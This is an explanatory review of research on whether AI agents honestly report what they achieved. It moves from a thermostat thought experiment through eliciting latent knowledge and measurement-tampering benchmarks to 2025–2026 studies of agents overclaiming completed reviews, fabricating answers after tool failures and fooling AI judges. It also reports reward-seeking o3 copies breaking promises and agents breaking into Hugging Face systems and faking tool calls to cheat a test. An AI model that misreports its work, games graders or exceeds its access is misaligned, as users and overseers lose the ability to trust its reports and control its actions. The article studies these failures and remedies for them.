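|---|---|---|
| Passes on the reading | Certainly honest | 0.957 |
| Passes on the reading | Fed a permanent "cold" signal with probability 0.2 | 0.889 |
| Also reports "cold" after half of all "warm" readings | Fed with probability 0.2 | 0.781 |
| Always reports "cold" | Either | 0.70 |

A report that the room is cold is informative only to the extent that the program would have sent a different report if the room were warm. A program that always reports "cold" is right 70 per cent of the time, because the room is cold that often, but the owner learns nothing from its reports.

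A report can also mislead by leaving something out. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 language models on conversations in which researchers had altered the record of what the model had written. When asked only to continue, every model mentioned tampering or editing in under 1 per cent of cases, although some could identify the changes when asked directly. The absence of a warning therefore shows very little about whether a program suspects its evidence, and an owner who wants to know should ask.

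### The price of a false claim

Suppose the program earns 1 for claiming success and 0 for admitting failure. If a claim is false, there is a 5 per cent chance that the owner will check the room and deduct 10. Let p be the program's probability that the room is cold. Claiming success is then worth

$$1 - 0.05 \times 10 \times (1 - p)$$

A program that is only 10 per cent sure of success has an expected penalty of 0.45 for claiming success, so the claim still brings an expected gain of 0.55. Even a program that is certain the room is warm gains 0.5 by reporting that it is cold.

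The owner could raise the penalty. If a is the chance of an audit and L is the penalty, claiming success pays whenever p is above 1 − 1/(aL). With audits still at 5 per cent, the results are as follows:

| Penalty for a false claim | Expected penalty if the program is certain it has failed | Confidence above which claiming success pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | Claiming always pays |
| 20 | 1 | 0 |
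| 40 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.9 |

A very large penalty creates the opposite problem. With a penalty of 200, the cautious program would report failure after one "cold" reading, even though it assigns a probability of 0.889 to the room being cold. The penalty is also the same for an honest mistake as for a lie, because the audit checks the claim against the room, not against the program's belief.

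These calculations assume that the program wants the payments. A program that cares only about the temperature might admit failure without being paid if the owner would then send a repairer.

### Paying for honest probabilities

The owner can do better by asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. A proper scoring rule is a way of paying for stated probabilities under which the agent expects to earn most by stating the one it actually holds. In a common version, the program states a probability q, the owner checks the room, and the program earns

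$$1 - (q - x)^2$$

where x is 1 if the room is cold and 0 if it is warm. If the program's real probability is p, its expected score is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

The program's statement affects only the last term, which is smallest when q equals p. At 10 per cent confidence, its expected score is 0.91 if it states 0.1 and 0.10 if it states 1.

Rare audits weaken this incentive but don't reverse it. If the owner audits 5 per cent of reports at random and gives the score only for those, exaggerating from 0.1 to 1 lowers the program's expected reward by about 0.04. A small reward for sounding confident can outweigh that. Suppose the owner likes good news and adds a bonus of b times the stated probability to every report. A program that thinks it has succeeded with probability p then does best by stating p + 10b, up to a maximum of 1. If b is 0.09, a program that is 10 per cent sure will report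 that it is certain.

Neither a penalty nor a scoring rule helps if the auditor reads the same false gauge. Suppose the gauge always reads "cold", and the program knows this and that the room is warm. The audit will confirm a false claim of success, so the claim earns 1 at no risk. Under the scoring rule, x is now the gauge's reading, so the program scores 0 for reporting the truth and 1 for saying it is certain the room is cold. If the program is deceived too, it will sincerely report success and pass every audit, and nobody will discover the mistake until someone checks the room without relying on the gauge.

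### Cohen's proposal

Another approach is to build an agent that doesn't want a favourable verdict for its own sake. Michael Cohen's *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* describes an agent that chooses actions, an evaluator that sends rewards, and an environment, all of which have access to the same record of actions, observations and rewards.

The agent assumes that the evaluator has a utility function over states and initial beliefs about the world's state. It also assumes that the evaluator updates those beliefs correctly, picks a possible history of the world at random according to them, and sends a reward equal to that history's utility. The agent tries to maximise the utility of the states that actually occur. It values rewards only as evidence about the evaluator's utility function.

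A commenter worked out a small example of how this agent uses rewards. The agent can move to states numbered 0 to 10, and it assigns equal probability to the evaluator wanting high numbers and wanting low ones. If it always chooses the same state, the two possibilities cancel out and its expected utility is 0. If it first moves to state 5, the reward shows which numbers the evaluator wants. It can then move to 10 or 0 accordingly, for an expected utility of 5.

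Cohen conjectures that such an agent will not try to deceive the evaluator. Rewards are more informative about what the evaluator wants when the evaluator knows more about the state of the world, so the agent has a reason to keep the evaluator well informed.

One commenter asked how the agent could deceive an evaluator who sees everything that it sees. Cohen replied that the evaluator might start with a mistaken belief. In Cohen's example, the agent can take a step that leads to a bad state, with a utility of −1 at each moment, that looks exactly like the best state, with a utility of 10. The evaluator wrongly thinks that this step probably has no effect. When it sees what looks like the best state, it is therefore 80 per cent sure that the state is real, and the reward averages 7.8. An agent that wanted rewards would take the step, but Cohen's agent knows that the true utility would be −1,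 so it actually tries to reach the best state instead.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could define the evaluator, or deception, precisely enough. Cohen answered that the evaluator can simply be a person at a keyboard. The agent's design doesn't use the concept of deception, so a poor definition would undermine the argument about the agent but not change what it does. Cohen accepted a different objection, that the evaluator may have an incentive to deceive the agent. An evaluator who disagrees with the agent about the state of the world could try to steer it by sending misleading rewards. Cohen thought that a human would be wiser to report honestly than to assume they knew something the AI didn't.

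The conjecture is somewhat plausible because the setup it describes removes the incentive for false claims found in the audit example. But Cohen did not prove it, and real people don't produce rewards in the way the agent assumes. The evaluator also sees the agent's full record, while the owner of a cold store may see only a one-line message, and even a person with the full record may not understand it.

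### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is about that last difficulty. It describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, called the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if a proposed sequence of actions is carried out. The AI searches for sequences whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

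To predict the video correctly in such a case, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. That information is latent knowledge, meaning knowledge the predictor has but does not output. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training the predictor to report it.

The obvious method is to add a reporter, a component that has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on simple cases where they are confident of the answer and hope it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

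Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator locates the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the list of actions.

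| What happens | What the predictor represents | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | It stays | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | It is gone | No | Yes |
| A thief fools the predictor too | It stays | Yes | Yes |

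The training data can contain only cases that people can judge correctly, like those in the top two rows. Both reporters give the same answers in these cases, so they get the same score. If the people who label the data sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

In the third row, the human simulator breaks the link between belief and statement, although nobody designed it to deceive and it may have no goal of doing so. The bottom row shows the limit of the whole project, because even a perfect direct translator would report what the predictor represents. If the predictor is deceived, the report will be honest but wrong.

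### Two proposals and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for any plausible case where it would fail. A single such case is enough to reject the proposal, because they want a method that would still work for AI systems far more capable than people.

One proposal is to collect better labels by having a person operate the vault and try to fool other people who are watching. The camera's software might have a hundred weaknesses. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them, while an observer checks three others and concludes that all is well. The operator knows what happened and labels the case correctly. A reporter that imitates the observer would now get this case wrong, but the direct translator would get it right.

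The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a much more thorough person. It checks all hundred weaknesses, finds number 9 and answers correctly throughout training. It fails only when the AI uses a method that no human knows, such as an undiscovered way to corrupt a computer's memory. Operators can't produce training cases for such methods because they don't know about them.

The other proposal keeps the data unchanged and rewards the reporter for using information that the predictor computes early. Suppose a thief steals the diamond and hides the theft behind a fake screen, which may later tear. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft occurs. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen tears, because that determines what a person watching the video would believe. A penalty for using later information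 should therefore favour the direct translator.

The breaker imagines a thief who rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is certain to show a diamond, it is already certain that people will think the diamond is safe, even though the thief has yet to decide. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think it is. If that shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty for waiting will favour a reporter that misses the theft.

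The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The same video can appear whether the diamond is safe or stolen, and only the direct translator's answers would differ between the two cases. But a reporter could also get this reward by randomising its answers.

None of these counterexamples shows that a method would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues say that it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find, and that simple methods might work well. Christiano gave a 50 per cent chance that some method works even in the worst case.

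### Measurement tampering in 2023

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, studied part of the problem experimentally in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They asked only whether a model's internal representations could show that several measurements of an outcome were all false. They built four text datasets, in which each example had several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer not used in training.

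| Dataset | True answer to find | Measurements | Training examples | Share in which every measurement is falsely positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | Is the diamond still in the vault when the code has run? | Shine, hardness and printed description of the contents | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 8% |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Will the AI really make the money? | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | 3,825 | 13% |
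| Edited texts | Did the original text meet a certain condition? | Three properties of the edited text | 5,313 | 2% |
| Computer functions | Is the function correct? | Results of individual tests | 113,560 | 4.5% |

One diamond program removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, and it overwrites the functions that report the shine and the description. All three measurements then indicate a diamond. In another example, a function that is supposed to add two numbers just doubles the first. It passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

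Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they may not. This imitates the situation of a developer who understands an AI's early, simple behaviour but not what it does after further training. The researchers trained language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements. They then looked for ways to separate real successes from false ones without using the true answers on the untrusted part. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

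The most successful method overall used examples of tampering that had only partly succeeded. If some measurements are positive and others negative, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones. They hoped it would also recognise fully successful tampering, which leaves all the measurements in agreement.

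This worked to varying degrees. On the diamond programs, four methods clearly beat simple baselines. On the stories, the probe did best but was far from perfect. On the edited texts, it beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers. On the computer functions, no method improved significantly on the baselines. The models had trouble predicting the test results for these functions, and the dataset contained no failed tampering that left strong evidence behind.

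Roger and colleagues wrote the false successes themselves or had another model write them, so no AI was trying to evade the detector. An accompanying post, also called *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering*, argues that detecting tampering may still be easier than eliciting knowledge in general, because a clumsy attempt often leaves evidence. If someone hacks one of two cameras, the videos won't match. The post also describes a weakness that matters for the cold store. When outsiders are trying to tamper with the sensors, the method can't tell whether the AI successfully defended them or the tampering worked, because signs of interference were plausible in both cases.

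### Work from 2025 and 2026

A related approach looks for successes that a model predicts for an unusual reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes separating cases where a model predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts only that the diamond will appear to stay. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested many detectors on language models that behave normally in some contexts and oddly in others. The detectors flag cases that differ substantially from those in training. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers thought such methods might be useful when the stakes are low, but were not ready for high-stakes use.

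*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem formally using causal diagrams. It shows that under certain circumstances, developers can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly by providing correct feedback during training. Much of the difficulty then lies in providing that feedback, since people most need the reporter for questions they can't answer themselves. The paper also formally defines goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent does well in training but has learned a goal that makes it act wrongly in other situations. A reporter that learned to match human judgements instead of the truth would be an example.

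*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use imperfect feedback. Developers train the model under a range of evaluators, from weak to strong, and tell it which standard applies. After training, they ask it to meet an ideal evaluator's standard. If it has learned what better evaluators have in common, it might report things that none of its actual evaluators could see. But it might instead learn to satisfy a slightly more careful human, like the reporter that checks all hundred weaknesses.

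Developers can also try to read a model's beliefs without asking it anything. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe in words the numbers that make up another copy's internal state. A third copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used this method when testing its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Independent methods supported these findings.

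This is substantial progress on the link between belief and statement, because it can reveal a belief that the model left out of its answer. But the descriptions can be wrong, and nobody can check them directly because, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows in advance what an internal state means. If a model can accurately reconstruct the state from a description, the description carries information about the state, but that model might interpret the words differently from a human reader.

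Even a perfect method for reading an agent's beliefs would not change the other two links. If an owner looked inside the trusting program after its gauge read "cold", they would find it confident that the room is cold, with no hint that it had never considered tampering. To find that out, the owner would also have to examine what the program assumes about its gauge.

As models put less of their reasoning into words, developers have more need for tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such tools.

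## How often do today's AI agents misreport what they achieved?

AI agents built on language models now use tools, such as file readers and databases, to review software, answer customers and write code, then report to the user what they did. Since late 2025, several research groups have checked these reports against the facts. The rates of false reporting they found range from zero to more than nine in ten, mainly because the groups set different tasks and count different things. Some compare the report with the agent's own record of its work, while others compare it with the state of the environment. A conflict with the record is stronger evidence of dishonesty, because the agent had that record available when it wrote the report.

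### Claims that contradict the agent's own record

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five long reviewing jobs. Three involved code: a security audit of a billing service, a security review of a company's infrastructure, and a decision on whether a payments program was ready for release. The other two were vetting 240 mathematical proofs and turning a software team's backlog into a plan. Each job covered between 100 and about 500 files. Each of the eight proprietary models could fit any one job's files in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The researchers didn't break any tools or encourage the agents to hide anything, and they asked the agents to say how they had scoped their review.

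The resulting test, OverclaimBench, counts a file as read if a single line unique to that file appears in a tool's output. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9 per cent). The agent claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues count both the false claims and the omissions as misleading, a total of 80.4 per cent of the incomplete reviews, though only the false claims are overclaims in the strict sense.

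| Model | Runs that left files unread | Incomplete reviews that claimed to be complete | Incomplete reviews that misled in either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 85% |
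| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 96% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, so its figures come from 40 runs, while every other model had 100. Grok-4.6 rarely claimed to have done a full review when it had not, but in two thirds of its incomplete reviews it did not mention that the review was incomplete.

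Smyth and colleagues also planted one to four serious defects in each collection, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers and a backup job that reported success while failing. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4 per cent. Agents missed defects mostly because they had not read the relevant lines, not because they made the false claim. They reported a defect 83.2 per cent of the time when they had read all the lines that revealed it, and 1.8 per cent of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more defects, 76.8 per cent, but their users knew to keep looking.

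Many of these programs let an agent hand parts of a job to subagents, which are other model sessions working under it. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues forbade subagents in 600 runs and required them in another 600.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that left files unread | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
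| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Misleading reports were rarer overall when agents used subagents, because more reviews were complete. But when a review was incomplete, agents using subagents were less likely to disclose it. This drop in disclosure came from the Claude models. The GPT models gave misleading reports on more than 90 per cent of incomplete reviews, with or without subagents.

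The agents' tools worked and the record was correct, so a faulty tool can't explain the overclaims in this study. The error arises later, either when the agent forms a belief about its own work or when it states that belief. The agents may have honestly miscounted, but then they should have made the false claim more often when they had missed only a few files. Instead, agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

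Delegation weakens this inference, since an agent's only evidence that its subagents read the files may be their claim that they did. Anthropic acknowledges in its report on Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". An agent that does this may be honestly mistaken about what the combined record contains.

The rates apply to long, tedious reviews, not to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues developed the jobs mostly by trying them on Claude Opus. They made the collections large partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming.

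### Claims that contradict the state of the world

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured false success by comparing agents' closing messages with the databases they were supposed to change. The main data are 9,876 public runs of τ²-bench, a simulation in which agents handle customers' requests about flights, shop orders and phone service. A program checks the database at the end of each run. If an agent says it has sent a refund but the database has no record of it, the run is a false success.

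The agents, from eight model families, failed in 1,730 runs. They claimed success in 616 of these, admitted failure in 753 and left the outcome unclear in 361. They falsely claimed success in 36 per cent of failed runs, but only 6 per cent of all runs. Among failed runs, the rate of false claims ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

The rate also depended on the setting. False successes made up 45 per cent of failures in the airline tasks and 47 per cent in retail, but 3 per cent in telecom. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the state independently, and so could contradict an agent that wrongly said the phone was working. That may explain the difference, but Advani treats it only as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain of this kind and produced just 15 false successes.

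A higher figure in the same study, 75.8 per cent, comes from older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on a set of tasks called AppWorld. It covers only failed runs in which the agent recorded whether it had succeeded, and only two agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure. It is weak evidence of how often current agents misreport what they achieved.

Unlike OverclaimBench, Advani's method can detect an error at any point between what happened and what the agent reports, so the false successes it finds may include honest mistakes. For example, an agent that misunderstood the customer and refunded the wrong order may believe that it has finished.

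### Why AI judges believed the agents

Companies often ask another language model to judge whether an agent has succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with several sets of instructions and scored them by AUROC, a ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents had never seen, did not help.

The judges treated confident wording as evidence that the work was done. They easily recognised failures the agent admitted, but gave much better marks to failures with a confident closing message. An agent's false claim misled the judges as it would mislead a customer. The judges included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better.

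Advani trained much simpler classifiers, which weigh the words and pairs of words in a conversation. They did better than any of the judges, scoring about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data. If staff reviewed the most suspicious 10 per cent of runs, they would find 72 per cent of the false successes using the classifier, compared with 13 per cent using the best judge, though half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

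The classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of false success, but it partly learned the vocabulary of one business. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, it scored below 0.70. It also doesn't check whether a refund exists. Advani then rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, which fooled both the classifiers and the judges in about 20 to 25 per cent of cases.

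### When tools fail or mislead

Researchers can start to separate dishonesty from honest error by controlling what an agent's tools return. If a tool clearly fails and the agent still reports success, the agent had accurate evidence and misjudged or misstated it. If the tool returns a convincing but false result, the agent may be honestly mistaken, like the cold-store program with a stuck gauge.

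*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on 200 tasks. Most of the failures built into the tasks were visible to the agents. In tasks where the file reader was broken, 62.5 per cent of answers on average did not mention it, ranging from 27.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 per cent for Kimi-K2. When the requested file was unreadable but a file with a similar name sat beside it, agents answered from the second file without saying so in 54 per cent of cases. Agents told to download a document that did not exist wrote a fake one and passed it off as real in 45 per cent of cases.

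The logs show that many of these agents had not been deceived. One searched a file for a drug dose, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose. Even the decoy was not false evidence in the relevant sense, because the agent had to choose to open a different file from the one the user had named. Guo and colleagues' results are therefore mainly about whether what an agent says matches what it has found.

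An agent doesn't always give a false report when its tool visibly fails. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made every tool result unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value without a warning or gave a false reason for refusing. Under their standard instructions, none of the answers were dishonest when the tool returned an error message, but 45.3 per cent were when it returned the status "ok" with the value blacked out.

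The contrast with Guo and colleagues' results may come from the pressure to answer. Many of their tasks required a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which leaves no obvious place to report a problem. Removing the format from the instructions lowered the rate of unreported failures from 87.5 to 47.5 per cent for one DeepSeek model, and by less for two others.

An "ok" status is false evidence of success, but a careful reader could notice the missing value. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested errors that were harder to spot. In some runs the tool returned an error message, and in others it returned a plausible wrong result, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60 per cent or a list with an item missing. Six models treated the error message as a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs and the wrong result as a problem in 58.8 per cent. They also reported a problem in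 26.8 per cent of runs where no error had been introduced. Compared with that baseline, a wrong result raised the rate by 32 percentage points and an error message raised it by about 65.

Incomplete data can mislead agents in a similar way. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents 2,100 times on tasks with a deliberate fault in one tool. When the tool refused access to a file, 15.3 per cent of runs ended in a confident wrong answer and 78.1 per cent in an honest failure. When the tool returned only part of the data, 38.3 per cent ended in a confident wrong answer. One agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, 32,000 dollars, as the total revenue, when the true total was 48,750.

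Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabrications, but an agent that correctly adds up every row it was given has only mistaken part of a table for the whole. That is a sincere error if nothing in the result suggested that rows were missing. In Sethi and colleagues' test, by contrast, a result that broke off before the requested value led to a dishonest answer only 3.5 per cent of the time. A value missing from a record is easier to notice than rows missing from a table.

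An experiment in *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) is the closest match to the stuck gauge. A tool sometimes reported success when the requested change had not happened, and sometimes reported failure when the change was already in place. Three models worked with and without a way to look up the actual state, and having it reduced wrong final claims by 27.8 percentage points. An agent that could not look up the state, and had no other sign of trouble, would have made its wrong claim sincerely.

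Few experiments isolate sincere error even this well. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of online services that agents use as tools, notes that benchmarks of tool use generally "assume an honest environment". Even experiments in which tools return false results mostly score the final answer or the agent's reaction, and don't establish what the model believed. It is therefore unknown how often current agents are sincerely mistaken about whether they succeeded.

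### Reports from ordinary use

In all of these studies, the researchers set the tasks. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, instead analysed 20,574 real sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. They found 16,118 moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58 per cent of these, or about 3,600, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying that an upload had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it had not.

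This is a share of objections, not of sessions, so it can't be compared with the rates from OverclaimBench. It also leaves out false reports that the developer never noticed or corrected without comment. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 48 per cent of the misreports, because the logs often don't record what the agent could see. The data therefore mix honest mistakes with claims the agent had reason to know were false.

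Developers' objections became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them were about misreporting. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards correct code more reliably than honest reporting because code is easier to test. Most episodes of every kind did no harm beyond wasting the developer's time and reducing their trust. In over 90 per cent of the cases with a visible resolution, the developer had to object before the agent fixed the problem.

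The models' developers report the same behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's reports on its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work in its report on GPT-5.6. In May 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, described agents that had invented accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. It found more cheating on its hardest tasks.

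### Why agents misreport

One explanation is that training rewards models for appearing to succeed. Models learn to carry out tasks partly through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores their attempts. If the grader can't tell finished work from a convincing claim to have finished, both earn the same reward, and the claim takes less effort. This is the audit calculation again, with a grader in place of the owner. The same habit could develop even with a perfect grader if the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported, because training would never have penalised a false claim.

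In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training makes a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader wants. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained two versions of each copy, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed.

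Each version then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. A copy from late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, describes a similar result in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

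This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on reward. It is weaker evidence about the agents in OverclaimBench, because the copies of o3 had no safety training and the tests did not involve claims about finished work. Smyth and colleagues cite more direct evidence from OpenAI, which blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful.

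Poor checking explains other results better. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a flight-booking agent that clicked a button, did not look at the next page and reported that everything had worked. It then added two flights to the user's real calendar as confirmed. No tool had given it false evidence of success. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents usually accepted incomplete or garbled data immediately. In 91 per cent of such runs, they repeated the faulty request at most once.

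Agents can also overstate how carefully they checked something. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to approve, it sometimes restated the faulty step correctly and then certified the proof. It seems to have recognised a familiar argument and described the version it expected. The approval may have been sincere, but some of these reports also claimed a line-by-line check.

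More reasoning does not reliably prevent misreporting. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the most false successes in Advani's data, reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Kraishan compared three models that reason at length with closely related models that don't, and found that the reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 points less often. But Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication rose by 8.3 points when they stopped agents from writing out their reasoning. Reasoning probably helps when an agent uses it to question a result, but it can do harm if the agent uses it to explain away a bad result.

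Overconfidence is harder to test, because none of these studies asked agents how sure they were and compared their answers with the results. Overconfidence about the outcome may explain why an agent confidently reports the total of an incomplete table, but it does not explain why an agent says it has read a file it never opened. Rewards for apparent success would better explain the false claim about the file, although Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation.

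### Remedies with measured effects

The most direct remedy is for the agent, or a program monitoring it, to check the actual state before anyone accepts the report. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a separate check that reads the state after each action, without changing it, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". "Unknown" matters because some systems take time to show a change, and an agent that reads the old state as a failure might repeat a payment. A check that covers only part of the task can still pass when the task is only partly done.

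Wang's 27.8-point reduction is the clearest measurement of how much such checks help. The benefit varied greatly between models, and it is probably smaller in ordinary work because Wang chose situations in which a check would matter.

Other checks compare the agent's answer with what its tools returned. Kaynar and colleagues added a program that looks for the answer's main figures in the tool outputs and recalculates totals, and a stronger language model that checks for repeated errors. Fabricated answers fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent of runs with a planned fault, and correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent. An earlier version, which only asked the language model whether the final answer was fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. But these checks can't correct false evidence. The program would accept the revenue figure of 32,000 dollars, because that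 was the right total for the rows the tool had returned.

Changing agents' instructions has had mixed results. Kraishan added a line asking agents to check each tool result, but the agents noticed no more problems than before. Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report anything unusual, which lowered the rate of unreported failures from 64–83 per cent to 25–50 per cent.

Sethi and colleagues got a much larger effect by giving the model a set way to report failure. Before answering, it had to write a line stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and dishonest answers fell from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent. None of the nine widely used agent frameworks they examined had instructions for what the model should do when a tool failed, and adding the line to three of them also lowered their rates of dishonest answers. However, every tool result in the test was unusable, so a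 model that always wrote "FAILED" would have done perfectly. The line also can't help when a false result looks usable.

Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5, which had been trained against deception, always said so when the document it was supposed to download did not exist. But when its file reader was broken, it failed to mention the problem 62.5 per cent of the time.

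The later GPT-5.6 models claimed a full review in 48.4 per cent of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench and misled in 93.6 per cent. All the files in that test were available, and the work was long but possible. Training these models to admit that a task is impossible does not seem to have taught them to admit that they stopped early. These figures don't compare the same model before and after the training, so the training may still have reduced false claims.

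Smyth and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's final report with trustworthy evidence from the whole run, when developers test a model and when they judge whether training has worked. The agent must not be able to alter that evidence. In August 2026, METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to read the records of their work. METR found clear evidence that the agents had faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 records.
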